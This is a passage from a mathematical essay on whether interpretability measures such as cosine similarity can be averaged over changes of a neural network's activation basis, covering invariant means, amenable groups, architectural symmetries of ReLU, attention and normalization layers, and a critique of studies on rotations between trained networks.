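As m shrinks to 0, only the first axis remains in the range, so it has probability c. As m grows, the range comes to include every line except the second axis, so those lines together also have probability c. The lines other than the two axes therefore have total probability 0, and the two axes together have probability 1. Rotating by 45 degrees moves the axes to the two diagonals, so by invariance the diagonals also have total probability 1. The axes and the diagonals are four different lines, so their total probability would be 2, which is impossible.

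In d dimensions, scaling one coordinate at a time shows in the same way that all the probability would lie on the d coordinate axes. This contradicts invariance under a rotation that takes each coordinate axis to a line that is not a coordinate axis. The proof extends to SL(2) if we replace diag(t, 1) with diag(t, 1/t), which divides slopes by t², and a similar change works for SL(d).

No distribution over lines in the plane is invariant under both rotations and positive scalings of the coordinates, though each has invariant distributions separately. Rotations preserve the uniform distribution over angles, and scalings preserve any distribution on the axes, since they map each axis to itself.

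Mironenco and Forré quote a general criterion that leads to the same conclusion. The lines correspond to the quotient of GL(2) by the subgroup that keeps one line in place. For the first axis, that subgroup is the upper triangular matrices. Because the Haar measure on GL(2) is invariant under multiplication from both sides, by the criterion the quotient has an invariant measure only if the subgroup's Haar measure is also invariant from both sides, and for upper triangular matrices it is not. *The Haar Measure* works out a simple case, the matrices with rows (x, y) and (0, 1) for positive x. Their left-invariant measure is dx dy/x², and their right-invariant measure is dx dy/x.

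### Averaging over the orbit

We could instead weight the distinct encodings equally, rather than the group members. An orbit can be much smaller than the group, as it is for u under permutations. If activations had a large enough stabilizer in GL(d), their orbit might support a uniform distribution even though the group doesn't.

For typical activations, the stabilizer contains only the identity. Suppose H has full rank d, so its n activation vectors span all d dimensions. If DH = H, then D fixes every activation vector and every linear combination of them, so D is the identity. Different matrices D therefore give different encodings, and the orbit is a copy of GL(d). A uniform distribution over the orbit would give one over GL(d), which is impossible. In the running example, the matrix with columns u and v is invertible, and its orbit is the set of all invertible 2-by-2 matrices.

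Layers with dead or redundant neurons can have activations of lower rank, which makes the stabilizer larger, but the orbit still has no invariant distribution unless the activation matrix H is zero. If H is nonzero, some input has a nonzero activation vector h. Each encoding in the orbit gives a line through the re-encoded vector Dh, so an invariant distribution over encodings would produce an invariant distribution over lines, and none exists. This holds for SL(d) as well as GL(d).

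The same fact undermines Elesedy and Zaidi's guarantee that averaging can't increase the expected squared error, because it requires a distribution of inputs that the group leaves unchanged. Lawrence and Harris note that most actions of non-compact groups have no such distribution. Molecules are different, they say, because a dataset can plausibly contain them in every orientation equally often. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to non-compact groups. For encodings under GL(d), the guarantee's assumption could hold only if the activations were all zero.

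### Quotients with finite volume

Some non-compact groups have quotients with finite invariant volume, and one can average a description over such a quotient if the subgroup being quotiented out doesn't change the description. For example, multiplying a neuron's positive activation by 10 doesn't change its first nonzero digit, so it is enough to consider scale factors between 1 and 10. These have Haar measure ln 10, and dividing the measure by ln 10 gives a probability distribution. Under this distribution, the first nonzero digit is 1 with probability log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, whatever the original activation.

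A classical result shows that the quotient of SL(d) by its subgroup of matrices with integer entries also has finite invariant volume. This subgroup is exactly the stabilizer in SL(d) of the grid of points with integer coordinates, so there is a uniform distribution over the grid's determinant-1 re-encodings.

Full-rank activations have no such symmetry. The quotient could be used for them only if the description satisfied q(gγE) = q(gE) for every g in SL(d) and every integer matrix γ of determinant 1. Cosine similarity fails this condition even when g is the identity. The matrix γ with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) sends u = (1, 1) to (2, 1) and v = (1, −1) to (0, −1), which changes their cosine similarity from 0 to −1/√5, or about −0.45.

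## Weaker averages: growing windows, invariant means and chosen distributions

An analyst who can't weight all encodings equally could average over a bounded range of them and let the range grow. For positive scalings, this removes the dependence on the starting encoding, but the answer depends on how the range grows. For GL(d), no linear averaging rule is invariant for all bounded descriptions. The remaining option is to choose a probability distribution over re-encodings, but the result depends on the starting encoding.

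### Growing windows

In the running example, re-encode u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) by diag(e^t, 1), which multiplies the first neuron's activation by e^t. Their cosine similarity becomes

(e^(2t) − 1)/(e^(2t) + 1) = tanh t,

which rises from −1 to 1 as t runs over the real line. The Haar measure gives equal weight to intervals of t of equal length, so averaging over a bounded window of scales means averaging tanh t uniformly over an interval.

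If the window runs from −T to T, the positive and negative values cancel, so the average is 0. If it runs from −T to 2T, the average is (ln cosh 2T − ln cosh T)/(3T), which tends to 1/3 as T grows, because the cosine is close to −1 on about a third of a long window and close to 1 on the rest.

Neither limit depends on the starting encoding. If the first neuron is already doubled at the start, tanh t becomes tanh(t + ln 2), which has the same effect as sliding the window by ln 2. The slide removes a piece of length ln 2 at one end and adds one at the other, so the average of any description between −1 and 1 changes by at most 2 ln 2 divided by the window's length. This bound is about 0.07 for the window from −10 to 10, and about 0.0007 for the window from −1000 to 1000.

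So both procedures are invariant in the limit, but they give different results. A window from −aT to bT gives (b − a)/(b + a), which can be anything from −1 to 1. The analyst now has to choose a window shape instead of an encoding.

Averages over symmetric windows, which treat stretching and shrinking alike, don't always converge as the window grows. Bondar and Milnes (1981), in *Amenability*, construct a bounded function whose averages over −T to T have no limit. For example, suppose a description outputs 1 when |t| lies between 2! and 3!, between 4! and 5!, and so on, and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.83 at T = 5!, 0.14 at T = 6! and 0.88 at T = 7!, and at later factorials it keeps alternating between values ever closer to 0 and 1. Nobody would use this description in practice, but a rule for all bounded descriptions has to handle it.

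The average cosine similarity over symmetric windows does converge as the windows grow. Suppose each of the d neurons has its own scale e^t, with every t ranging independently from −T to T. When T is large, one neuron's scale usually dwarfs all the others. The cosine is then close to 1 if that neuron's activations on the two inputs have the same sign, and close to −1 if the signs are opposite. Each neuron is equally likely to have the largest scale, so if no activation is zero, the average tends to the fraction of neurons whose signs agree minus the fraction whose signs disagree.

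This is a reasonable invariant description, but an analyst could have computed it directly from the signs. It also comes entirely from encodings in which one neuron dominates the rest. Bondar and Milnes note that an invariant average over a non-compact group is 0 for any function that tends to 0 at infinity. The result therefore doesn't depend on how a description behaves on any bounded range of encodings, including those near the trained one.

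### Invariant means and amenable groups

A mean on a group is a linear rule m that assigns to each bounded function f on the group a number between the lower and upper bounds of f. The mean is invariant if replacing f(g) by f(gh) never changes m(f). A group is amenable if it has an invariant mean. Setting f(g) = q(gE) turns an invariant mean into an average of the description q that doesn't depend on the encoding E.

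A mean also gives each set of group members a weight, with weight 1 for the whole group. These weights are only finitely additive, so the weights of disjoint sets add up to the weight of their union when there are finitely many sets, but may not when there are infinitely many. An invariant mean on the scalings of one neuron avoids the contradiction over shells because it gives each shell weight 0 and the union of all shells weight 1.

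The growing windows are an instance of a general construction. *Introduction to Arithmetic Groups* defines a Følner sequence as a sequence of sets F₁, F₂, … with finite positive Haar measure μ such that

μ(F_n △ cF_n)/μ(F_n) → 0

for every group member c, uniformly over compact sets of c. Here F △ cF contains the points that belong to exactly one of the two sets. For the window from −T to T, a slide by s gives the ratio 2|s|/(2T), which tends to 0. The windows from −T to 2T also form a Følner sequence. As *Global optimality under amenable symmetry constraints* (2024) explains, a well-behaved group is amenable exactly when it has such a sequence.

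Even when window averages don't converge, a compactness argument shows that one can consistently choose a limit point for every bounded function. This rule is an invariant mean, but the argument gives no formula for it. Bondar and Milnes add that on a non-compact group, no sequence of probability densities converges to an invariant mean for every bounded function, so an analyst can't compute one by sampling from wider and wider distributions. There are also many different invariant means. For example, the windows from −T to T give a mean that assigns 0 to the cosine of u and v, while the windows from −T to 2T give one that assigns 1/3.

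*Global optimality under amenable symmetry constraints* points out that ordinary sample averages are also Følner averages, taken over shifts of a sequence of observations. They behave much better because shifts leave the distribution of the observations unchanged, so a law of large numbers is available. Encodings have no distribution that scalings leave unchanged.

Many non-compact groups are amenable. Bondar and Milnes give as examples the group of invertible upper triangular matrices and every commutative group, which includes the group of positive scalings. They also state that a group is amenable if it has an amenable closed normal subgroup with an amenable quotient. It follows that the group generated by permutations and positive scalings is amenable.

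### GL(d) has no invariant mean

For d = 2, let a be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and let b be the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). For larger d, put each in the top left corner of a d × d identity matrix. Then a and b generate a free group, which means that two different strings of a, a⁻¹, b and b⁻¹ give different matrices if neither string has a letter next to its own inverse.

We can prove this for d = 2 as follows. The matrix aⁿ sends (x, y) to (x + 2ny, y). If |x| < |y| and n is not 0, then |x + 2ny| ≥ 2|y| − |x| > |y|. So every nonzero power of a moves vectors from the region |x| < |y| into the region |x| > |y|, and nonzero powers of b move them back. A string that starts and ends with powers of a therefore moves vectors out of the first region and can't equal the identity. Conjugating any other nonempty string by a suitable power of a puts it into this form, so it can't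 equal the identity either. The matrices in this free group have integer entries, so any two different ones differ by at least 1 in some entry, which makes the group discrete.

Two invertible matrices g and g′ belong to the same family if g′ = gw for some w in the free group. If we choose one representative from each family, every invertible matrix is a representative times exactly one string w. We say the matrix "ends in a" if w does, and likewise for the other three letters. Because the free group is discrete, we can choose the representatives so that the four sets of matrices, one for each final letter, are measurable.

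Suppose GL(d) had an invariant mean, and let p(a), p(a⁻¹), p(b) and p(b⁻¹) be the weights of the four sets. The sets don't overlap, so the weights sum to at most 1. Re-encoding by a replaces g with ga, which ends in a unless g ends in a⁻¹. By invariance,

p(a) = 1 − p(a⁻¹),

so p(a) + p(a⁻¹) = 1. The same reasoning gives p(b) + p(b⁻¹) = 1. The four weights then sum to 2, which is a contradiction. Since a and b have determinant 1, the proof also covers SL(d). The two matrices also rule out an invariant mean over lines through the origin of the plane. The images of the region |x| < |y| under a, a², a³ and so on are disjoint, so the lines in that region have total weight 0. Powers of b show the same for |x| > |y|. Each of the two remaining lines has infinitely many different images under powers of a, so it too has weight 0.

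Growing windows in GL(d) fail because too much of their measure lies near the edge. For example, if the window is the set of 2-by-2 matrices with determinant 1 and condition number up to κ, then for large κ, re-encoding by diag(2, 1/2) moves about 41% of the window outside itself. Increasing κ further doesn't reduce this share.

### Means over inner products

Cosine similarity and CKA depend on the matrix D only through the inner product it induces, (Dx)·(Dy) = xᵀPy with P = DᵀD, which is the same for D and RD whenever R is a rotation. One might hope to average over inner products instead of matrices, because a set that a group acts on can have an invariant mean even when the group itself has none. Bartholdi's *Amenability of groups and G-sets* (2017) traces such means to John von Neumann's work of 1929.

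No invariant mean over inner products exists here. Suppose M were one, and take any bounded function f on GL(d). For each P, let f̂(P) be the average of f over all matrices D with DᵀD = P. These are the matrices RD₀ for one fixed D₀, with R running over O(d), the stabilizer of the standard inner product. Since O(d) is compact, we can take this average using its Haar probability measure. Replacing f(D) by f(Dh) replaces f̂(P) by f̂(hᵀPh), which doesn't change the value of M. The rule that sends f to M(f̂) would therefore be an invariant mean on GL(d), which has none.

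For cosine similarity, there is a more direct proof that no invariant mean exists. An invertible matrix can carry any linearly independent pair of vectors to any other, so an invariant mean would give the cosine of every such pair the same value c. Replacing (x, y) with (x, −y) reverses the sign of the cosine, so c = −c and therefore c = 0. But the cosines of a triangle's three angles sum to more than 1 under any inner product, so the mean of their sum would have to be at least 1. This is a contradiction, because means are additive and the three separate means sum to 0.

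### Why rotations escape

For d ≥ 3, O(d) also contains free groups on two generators, yet it has an invariant average, given by its Haar probability measure. The argument from string endings fails for O(d) at the step that chooses representatives. Bondar and Milnes point out that the free subgroup of the rotations in three dimensions is not closed. It has non-identity elements arbitrarily close to the identity, whereas the integer matrices stay a minimum distance apart.

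Sets such as "ends in a" are then not measurable, however one chooses the representatives, so the Haar measure does not assign them a weight and no contradiction follows. An average that had to assign a weight to every subset of the rotations would lead to the contradiction. This contradiction is the source of the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which a ball splits into finitely many pieces that reassemble into two balls of the original size. Interpretability descriptions are measurable in practice, so averaging them over O(d) avoids this problem.

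### Invariant tests in statistics

Statisticians met the same problem when they asked whether a procedure should give the same result in any units or coordinates. In *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, Lehmann and Romano average a hypothesis test over a group with the same formula as the Reynolds operator. This requires an invariant probability distribution. They meet a similar obstacle with prior distributions. If a problem stays the same when all the data shift by a constant, the natural prior for an unknown mean gives every interval a weight proportional to its length. Statisticians call this prior improper because its total weight is infinite. Lehmann and Romano suggest approximating it with normal distributions of growing variance.

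Whether such approximations can be trusted depends on whether the group is amenable. Bondar and Milnes report Stone's result that, under regularity conditions, conclusions from suitable growing windows approach those from the improper uniform prior exactly when the group is amenable. They also describe his example on the free group with two generators, where the uniform prior assigns a 75% probability to a set containing the true value, but the set contains it only 25% of the time.

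A simple model reproduces these figures. Someone takes a hidden string of the letters a, a⁻¹, b and b⁻¹, multiplies it on the right by a random letter and shows you the result. This lengthens a nonempty string with probability 3/4 and shortens it with probability 1/4. A nonempty result could have come from four hidden strings, three of which are longer than the result. The uniform prior weights all four equally, so it implies a 75% probability that the string became shorter.

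For amenable groups, the Hunt–Stein theorem shows that requiring a test to be invariant does not worsen the best achievable worst-case performance. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Hunt-Stein theorem* dates the result to 1946. For any test of a problem that the group leaves unchanged, the theorem guarantees an invariant test (up to exceptions of probability 0) whose chance of rejecting the hypothesis always lies between the original test's lowest and highest chances across equivalent situations. The proof averages the original test over a sequence of increasingly invariant distributions and takes a limit.

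GL(p) doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions when p ≥ 2, and Lehmann and Romano give a counterexample by Stein. Let X and Y be independent normal vectors in p dimensions with mean zero. X has an unknown invertible covariance matrix Σ, and Y has covariance ΔΣ. The task is to decide whether Δ ≤ Δ₀ or Δ ≥ Δ₁, where Δ₀ < Δ₁. Applying the same invertible matrix to both vectors changes Σ but not Δ, so the problem is invariant under GL(p).

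With probability 1, X and Y are linearly independent, and GL(p) can then map them to any other linearly independent pair. An invariant test must therefore reject with the same probability α for all such pairs, so it detects a large Δ no more often than it raises a false alarm. A better test uses only the first coordinate and rejects when Y₁²/X₁² is above a threshold. The unknown variance of that coordinate cancels in the ratio, so the test has the same error rates for every Σ. With Δ₀ = 1 and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, it detects Δ = 100 about 42% of the time, compared with 5% for the invariant test.

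The useful test depends on the coordinates, because changing the encoding changes the first coordinate and sometimes the test's result. Its error rates, however, are the same in every encoding. For interpretability, this suggests that a description can be reliable in every encoding without being invariant. The counterexample has only two vectors in at least two dimensions, and Kornblith and colleagues proved that every invariant similarity score is constant in this kind of setting.

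With more data, invariance under GL(p) can be harmless. Lehmann and Romano discuss Hotelling's T² test, which is invariant under GL(p) and checks whether a multivariate normal distribution has mean zero. For p = 2, statisticians have proved that it has the best worst-case performance of any test, by working first with a smaller group that does satisfy the Hunt–Stein conditions.

### Choosing a distribution

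An analyst could also choose a probability distribution over GL(d) and average over it. This average always exists for bounded descriptions, and sampling can estimate it, but it depends on the starting encoding. The table compares averages of the cosine similarity from two equivalent starting encodings: the original u and v, and the encoding that doubles the first neuron.

| Distribution over re-encodings | Average from u and v (cosine 0) | Average after doubling neuron 1 (cosine 0.6) |
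|---|---|---|
| diag(e^t, 1), t uniform from −ln 20 to ln 20 | 0 | 0.23 |
| diag(e^t, 1), t uniform from −10 to 10 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 2-by-2 matrices with independent standard normal entries | 0 | 0.50 |

The first row limits the condition number of the re-encoding to 20. The condition number measures distortion relative to the starting encoding, so someone who starts from a different encoding and applies the same limit averages over a different set of encodings.

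Averaging over Gaussian matrices is exactly invariant under O(d), because rotating the activations first doesn't change the distribution of the re-encoded activations. But the average still depends on the starting lengths and angles, and it follows them more closely in wider layers. With 1,000 neurons, averaging barely changes the cosine it was supposed to correct, moving it from 0.6 to about 0.5998. Each neuron of the re-encoded layer is an independent random projection of the original activations, and together the 1,000 projections reproduce the original angle almost exactly.

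No other distribution over GL(d) has much more exact invariance than this. Any distribution gives some compact set K of invertible matrices probability above 1/2. If re-encoding by h leaves the distribution unchanged, then Kh also has probability above 1/2, so it must overlap K, and h must lie in the compact set K⁻¹K. The re-encodings that preserve a distribution therefore form a compact group, and every compact group of invertible matrices preserves some inner product.

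Approximate invariance is possible for amenable groups. *Computable Folner sequences of amenable groups* (2025) states Reiter's criterion that a group is amenable if and only if, for any finite list of its members and any tolerance, some probability distribution changes by less than the tolerance under every member of the list. The wide window in the second row of the table illustrates this for scalings.

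In GL(d), for some short lists of equivalent encodings, no distribution gives every encoding the same average. Whatever distribution the analyst picks, the average cosines of the three angles of the triangle with corners 0, u and v sum to more than 1, so at least one of them is above 1/3. Reversing one of the two vectors that form this angle gives an average below −1/3. The two averages therefore differ by more than 2/3, even though some invertible matrix carries the first pair of vectors to the second, which makes the pairs equivalent encodings of the same two activations. For a fixed distribution, the gap can approach 2, because an encoding in which the two activations are nearly parallel gives an average near 1, and reversing one of them gives an average near −1.

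A chosen distribution still makes sense when the analyst wants to know how sensitive a description is to a particular amount of re-encoding, as in Cain's experiment with condition numbers. It would also make sense if the weights reflected something real, such as how often training produces each encoding. In either case the distribution helps define the question, so the analyst should report it with the answer.

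In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) face a similar choice in testing whether two networks use the same high-level algorithm without first identifying the algorithm. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if the same networks implement both. Their method generates other implementations of each network's algorithm, for instance by altering components that don't affect the network's behaviour on the task. It then checks whether linear comparisons of activations can distinguish the two networks' implementations, with a score near 1 meaning that they can't.

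The method was tested on small transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, with 100 variants for each of six hand-coded algorithms. Comparisons among the four algorithms that sort the numbers scored 0.43 on average. Comparisons between these four and the two that count duplicates scored 0.01.

Their theorem about the method holds for any probability distribution over implementations because the bound contains probabilities under the chosen distribution, so it doesn't show that the score is independent of that choice. In a footnote, they assume uniform sampling "for the sake of argument" to explain why two identical sets of implementations should be indistinguishable. That explanation needs only independent draws from one common distribution, so it would also work for a set that has no uniform distribution. In practice, though, the alterations determine the distribution,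 and two networks with the same algorithm could produce different distributions.

Sun and Toneva acknowledge that changing the basis of a hidden layer, with a matching change in the next computation, gives another valid description of the same network. Their implementations come from altered components and constructed variants, so they do not need to sample from GL(d), the group of all changes of basis. Extending the method to all of GL(d) would require choosing a distribution over it, and the score could then depend on that choice.

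## Which changes of encoding a trained network leaves free

The argument for averaging starts from the premise that all the encodings (DH, WD⁻¹), with D in GL(d), are equivalent. The next layer's weights can always undo D, but something must first apply D to the activations. An extra step, as in Cain's experiments, can apply any invertible matrix. The network's existing layers can apply only some of these matrices, depending on what comes just before the activations.

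### Linear maps and neurons

Suppose the activations h = Vx, where V is a weight matrix, go directly into another weight matrix W. Replacing V by DV and W by WD⁻¹ leaves the product WV unchanged for every invertible D, so the premise that the encoding can be changed freely holds exactly. Attention heads contain such pairs of matrices, but most other layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron between the two.

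One common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Write h = ReLU(z), where z is the output of the previous weights and bias. Adjusting those weights can turn z into Az for any invertible A, so D is available if some A satisfies

ReLU(Az) = D ReLU(z) for every z.

Let e_j be the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Setting z = −e_j makes the right-hand side 0, so −Ae_j has no positive entries and column j of A has no negative ones. Setting z = e_j then gives Ae_j = De_j, so D = A. Now take two different neurons j and k and set z = e_j − e_k. The right-hand side is still De_j, so in each row i

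max(0, a_ij − a_ik) = a_ij.

If a_ij and a_ik were both positive, the left-hand side would be smaller than the right. Each row of A therefore has only one nonzero entry, and because A is invertible, these entries lie in different columns. So D is a permutation combined with a positive scaling of each neuron. Every such matrix works, since ReLU(tz) = t ReLU(z) for positive t.

This group is much smaller than GL(d). It is amenable, but it has no uniform distribution because it contains the scalings of a single neuron.

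The earlier example, in which re-encoding changed a cosine from 0 to 0.6, can't occur just after a ReLU. Activations there have no negative entries, so two of them are perpendicular only if no neuron is active for both. Permutations and positive scalings can't change that. Other cosines can change. For example, the activations (1, 1) and (1, 0) have cosine 0.71, and diag(t, 1) changes it to t/√(t² + 1), which can be anything between 0 and 1.

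Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of suitable matrices A the intertwiner group of the nonlinear function. They compute it for seven functions by comparing derivatives. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, has the same group as ReLU. The groups for the sigmoid and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, contain only permutations.

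Replacing ReLU with GELU therefore turns a non-compact group into a finite one, so every description has an exact average over the group. The two functions are similar, however, so scalings are still approximate symmetries. Godfrey and colleagues measured the gap between GELU(tz) and t GELU(z) for standard normal z. For large t, the root-mean-square gap is about 0.127t, roughly a fifth of the typical size of t GELU(z). The gap is small for t near 1, so whether mild rescalings count as equivalent depends on how much error the analyst accepts.

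Many recent language models use gated layers, which multiply the output of a nonlinear function by a linear output, neuron by neuron. Scaling a neuron's linear output by any nonzero factor and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged, so the group is again non-compact.

### Rotating the neuron basis

The only rotations that ReLU and GELU layers can absorb are permutations. Averaging over O(d) is well defined for these layers, but it would treat many encodings as equivalent even though the layers can't produce them.

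Godfrey and colleagues transformed the weights just before one ReLU in a small image classifier, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers. Random permutations and scalings reduced accuracy much less than random rotations, which no later weight matrix can undo.

Godfrey and colleagues also asked whether the neuron axes are special for interpretability. They used network dissection, which counts a unit as interpretable if it matches a single concept from a predefined list. They applied it to three ImageNet classifiers while gradually rotating the activations away from the neuron axes. In a standard ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU at the layer in question, the number of interpretable units fell as the rotation increased. The number stayed about the same in a ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU, and it rose in a ConvNeXt, which also has no nonlinear function there.

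The results fit Godfrey and colleagues' proof that the group for ReLU consists of exactly the invertible matrices that permute the positive half-axes, and that any finite set of half-lines the group preserves must lie along the axes. The flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two models without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units in every basis and so had fewer to lose. Having fewer units doesn't explain the rise in the ConvNeXt, which suggests that neurons aren't always a good basis even for a method designed around them.

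The architecture's symmetries account for only part of the difference between separately trained networks. In another experiment, Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one classifier to the later layers of another. When the connection could be any linear map plus a constant, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals, which were about 91% accurate. Restricting the connection to permutations and positive scalings lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer.

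### Attention heads

An attention head moves information between positions in a text. It computes a query vector q and a key vector k at each position, and the inner product of one position's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. Multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix Λ and the keys by its inverse transpose preserves every inner product:

(Λq)·(Λ⁻ᵀk) = qᵀΛᵀΛ⁻ᵀk = q·k.

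Each head also computes value vectors, takes a weighted average of them, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. These steps are linear once the attention weights are fixed, so again we can apply any invertible map to the values and undo it in the output matrix. The symmetry group at both sites is the full general linear group, with the head's width in place of d, so neither site has a uniform distribution or an invariant mean.

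Rotary position embeddings, which many language models use, reduce this freedom for queries and keys. They divide the coordinates into pairs and turn each pair by an angle proportional to the position in the text, at a different speed for each pair. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out what remains. If R(τ) is the combined turn for two positions a distance τ apart, their score is qᵀR(τ)k. Multiplying queries by Λ and keys by Λ′ preserves all scores if

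ΛᵀR(τ)Λ′ = R(τ) for every τ.

Setting τ = 0 gives Λ′ = Λ⁻ᵀ as before, and the other values of τ then require Λ′ to commute with every R(τ). Since the pairs turn at different speeds, Λ′ can't mix them, and within each pair it must be a rotation times a positive scale. For a head of width 64, this reduces the number of free parameters from 4,096 to 64. The group is still non-compact because of the scales, but it is commutative and therefore amenable.

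The remaining scales are enough to change the angles between keys. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards stored keys according to their cosine similarity, and Yao and colleagues point out that two equivalent encodings can lead it to discard different keys. They propose measuring the distance between two keys by

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂),

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries. This is the mean squared change in the score when one key replaces the other. Any re-encoding that stretches the keys shrinks the queries to match, so the distance is invariant without any averaging over encodings.

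### The residual stream

Transformers carry activations from layer to layer in a running sum, the residual stream. Each block computes something from the stream and adds the result to it. Because all blocks share this sum, a re-encoding has to be the same throughout the network. *ARO* (2026) notes that the embeddings, every layer and the output head must all use the same rotation.

Most blocks normalize the stream before reading it, commonly with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root-mean-square size of its entries. Up to a constant factor this turns x into x/|x|. A re-encoding D passes through the normalization if some matrix D′ satisfies

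Dx/|Dx| = D′x/|x| for every nonzero x.

Then D⁻¹D′ sends every vector to a multiple of itself, so it is a constant c times the identity. Hence |Dx| = |x|/c for every x. Since D multiplies all lengths by the same factor, it is a rotation times a constant.

Both kinds of re-encoding preserve the network's function. *QuaRot* (2024) restates a theorem to this effect for rotations and credits it to Ashkboos and colleagues. Normalization removes the overall scale, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by 0. The freedom to change this scale makes the group non-compact, but cosines and CKA don't depend on it. Once an analyst fixes the scale, only the compact group O(d) remains, so averaging works.

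RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and unequal gains don't commute with rotations. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, one can absorb the gains into the next weight matrix. If the gains are the diagonal of a matrix Γ and the next weights are W, replacing W by WΓ and setting every gain to 1 doesn't change the network's output.

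LayerNorm, an older normalization, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites LayerNorm as a centering matrix followed by RMSNorm, a gain and an offset. The centering matrix can move into the weights that write to the residual stream, and the gains into the weights that read from it. The rewritten network has the same rotational freedom as one that uses RMSNorm.

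| Site (width at least 2) | Re-encodings that the weights can absorb | Compact? | Amenable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two matrices | all invertible maps | no | no |
| After ReLU | permutations and positive scalings | no | yes |
| After GELU, without a gate | permutations | yes | yes |
| Queries and keys | all invertible maps | no | no |
| Queries and keys with rotary positions | a rotation and a scale for each pair of coordinates | no | yes |
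| Values and outputs | all invertible maps | no | no |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | rotations and one overall scale | yes, once the scale is fixed | yes |

### Do separately trained networks differ by a random rotation?

The table lists the encodings a network could have, but training may produce some of them more often than others. There is a theoretical reason to expect training to produce every rotation of the residual stream with equal probability. Networks usually start from random weights whose distribution is the same in every direction, and once the learned gains are removed, rotating the starting weights rotates the path that plain gradient descent takes.

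Most language models, however, are trained with variants of Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately and so depend on the axes. QuaRot also gives a reason to doubt that training picks the axes at random. It rotates language models to remove outliers from their activations, which makes 4-bit arithmetic practical. If the axes were already random, a random rotation shouldn't help.

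*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested the idea with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes the weights, and its decoder adds up the weighted directions. McCann trained one on the residual stream of one network and applied it to other networks with the same architecture but different random seeds. McCann measured reconstruction quality by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean.

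The experiments used a toy transformer with 104,000 parameters, trained to check nested brackets, and nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters. Without correction, the autoencoder did worse than predicting the mean at most sites inside both models. McCann then fitted one rotation R per pair of networks and site, choosing the R that brought the two sets of activations closest together. After this rotation, explained variance rose to within 0.025 of what the autoencoder achieved on its own network in the toy model, and to between 0.85 and 0.99 in Pythia.

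To see whether R looked like a draw from the Haar distribution, McCann measured its distance from the identity matrix I, the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. For a rotation,

|R − I|² = 2d − 2 tr R,

and the trace of a uniformly random rotation has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With d = 512, the distance should be 32.00, give or take about 0.03. The mean in Pythia was 31.99, which is within 0.1% of the prediction.

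This tests only the trace, and a permutation that moves every coordinate also has trace 0. McCann also compared the eigenvalues of R with those of random rotations, which spread almost evenly around the unit circle, and found no detectable difference. But a cyclic shift of the 512 coordinates has evenly spaced eigenvalues and would pass both tests. McCann rules out permutations separately, by showing that R is hardly closer to the nearest permutation than a random rotation would be. Other structured matrices remain possible, because eigenvalues don't show which directions R maps to which. The data also come from only eight pairs of networks, all sharing one network, while a rotation of a 512-dimensional space has 130,816 free parameters.

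The distances between the toy networks are evidence against a uniform distribution. Networks trained with no shared weights had distances between 10.80 and 11.25, and McCann describes these as matching the predicted 11.31 to within 5%. But a distance of 10.80 corresponds to a trace of about 5.7, which is nearly six standard deviations from 0. All the toy networks use the same fixed six-dimensional code for position, which may keep part of the space fixed.

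Another result is hard to reconcile with the runs differing by a random rotation. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia run and matched the decoder directions across runs without rotating them. The best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. After a random rotation, the best match among the dictionary's 4,096 directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16. McCann concludes that decoders align while encoders don't, but a rotation of the activations should rotate both. Perhaps the decoders match because the autoencoders started from the same random directions, many of which barely moved in training.

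The recovered reconstruction scores also don't establish that the networks learned the same features, because a rotation could restore most of the score by matching covariances. In the toy, the same autoencoder reconstructed Gaussian noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the right mean and covariance. McCann's comparison of individual features is more direct. Across Pythia runs, rotation raised the correlation between a feature's activity in the two networks from nearly 0 to between 0.25 and 0.44, a clear improvement but still far from agreement.

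I take the study as fairly good evidence that a rotation captures much of the difference between residual streams, and as weak evidence that the rotation is uniformly (Haar) distributed. If both claims held up, training would supply a compact group, which, unlike GL(d), has a natural probability distribution. The result covers only residual streams in two architectures, not queries, keys or neurons. In a companion essay, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to scrutinize the Haar claim in particular and notes that nobody has tested it on models above 10 billion parameters.

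Separately trained networks also aren't exact re-encodings of each other. McCann searched for symmetries that would align the toy networks' weights, but the mean squared error of the worst-aligned weight matrix stayed above 0.26, compared with a target of 0.001. Inside attention heads, the search allowed only rotations, although any invertible map would have preserved the function, so it may have missed better alignments.

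### How much freedom to allow

The LessWrong essay on coordinate freedom is the most permissive, allowing even nonlinear maps as long as they are smooth and reversible. A uniform average over these maps is impossible, because taking each map's derivative at the origin would turn a uniform distribution over them into an invariant distribution over GL(d), which cannot exist.

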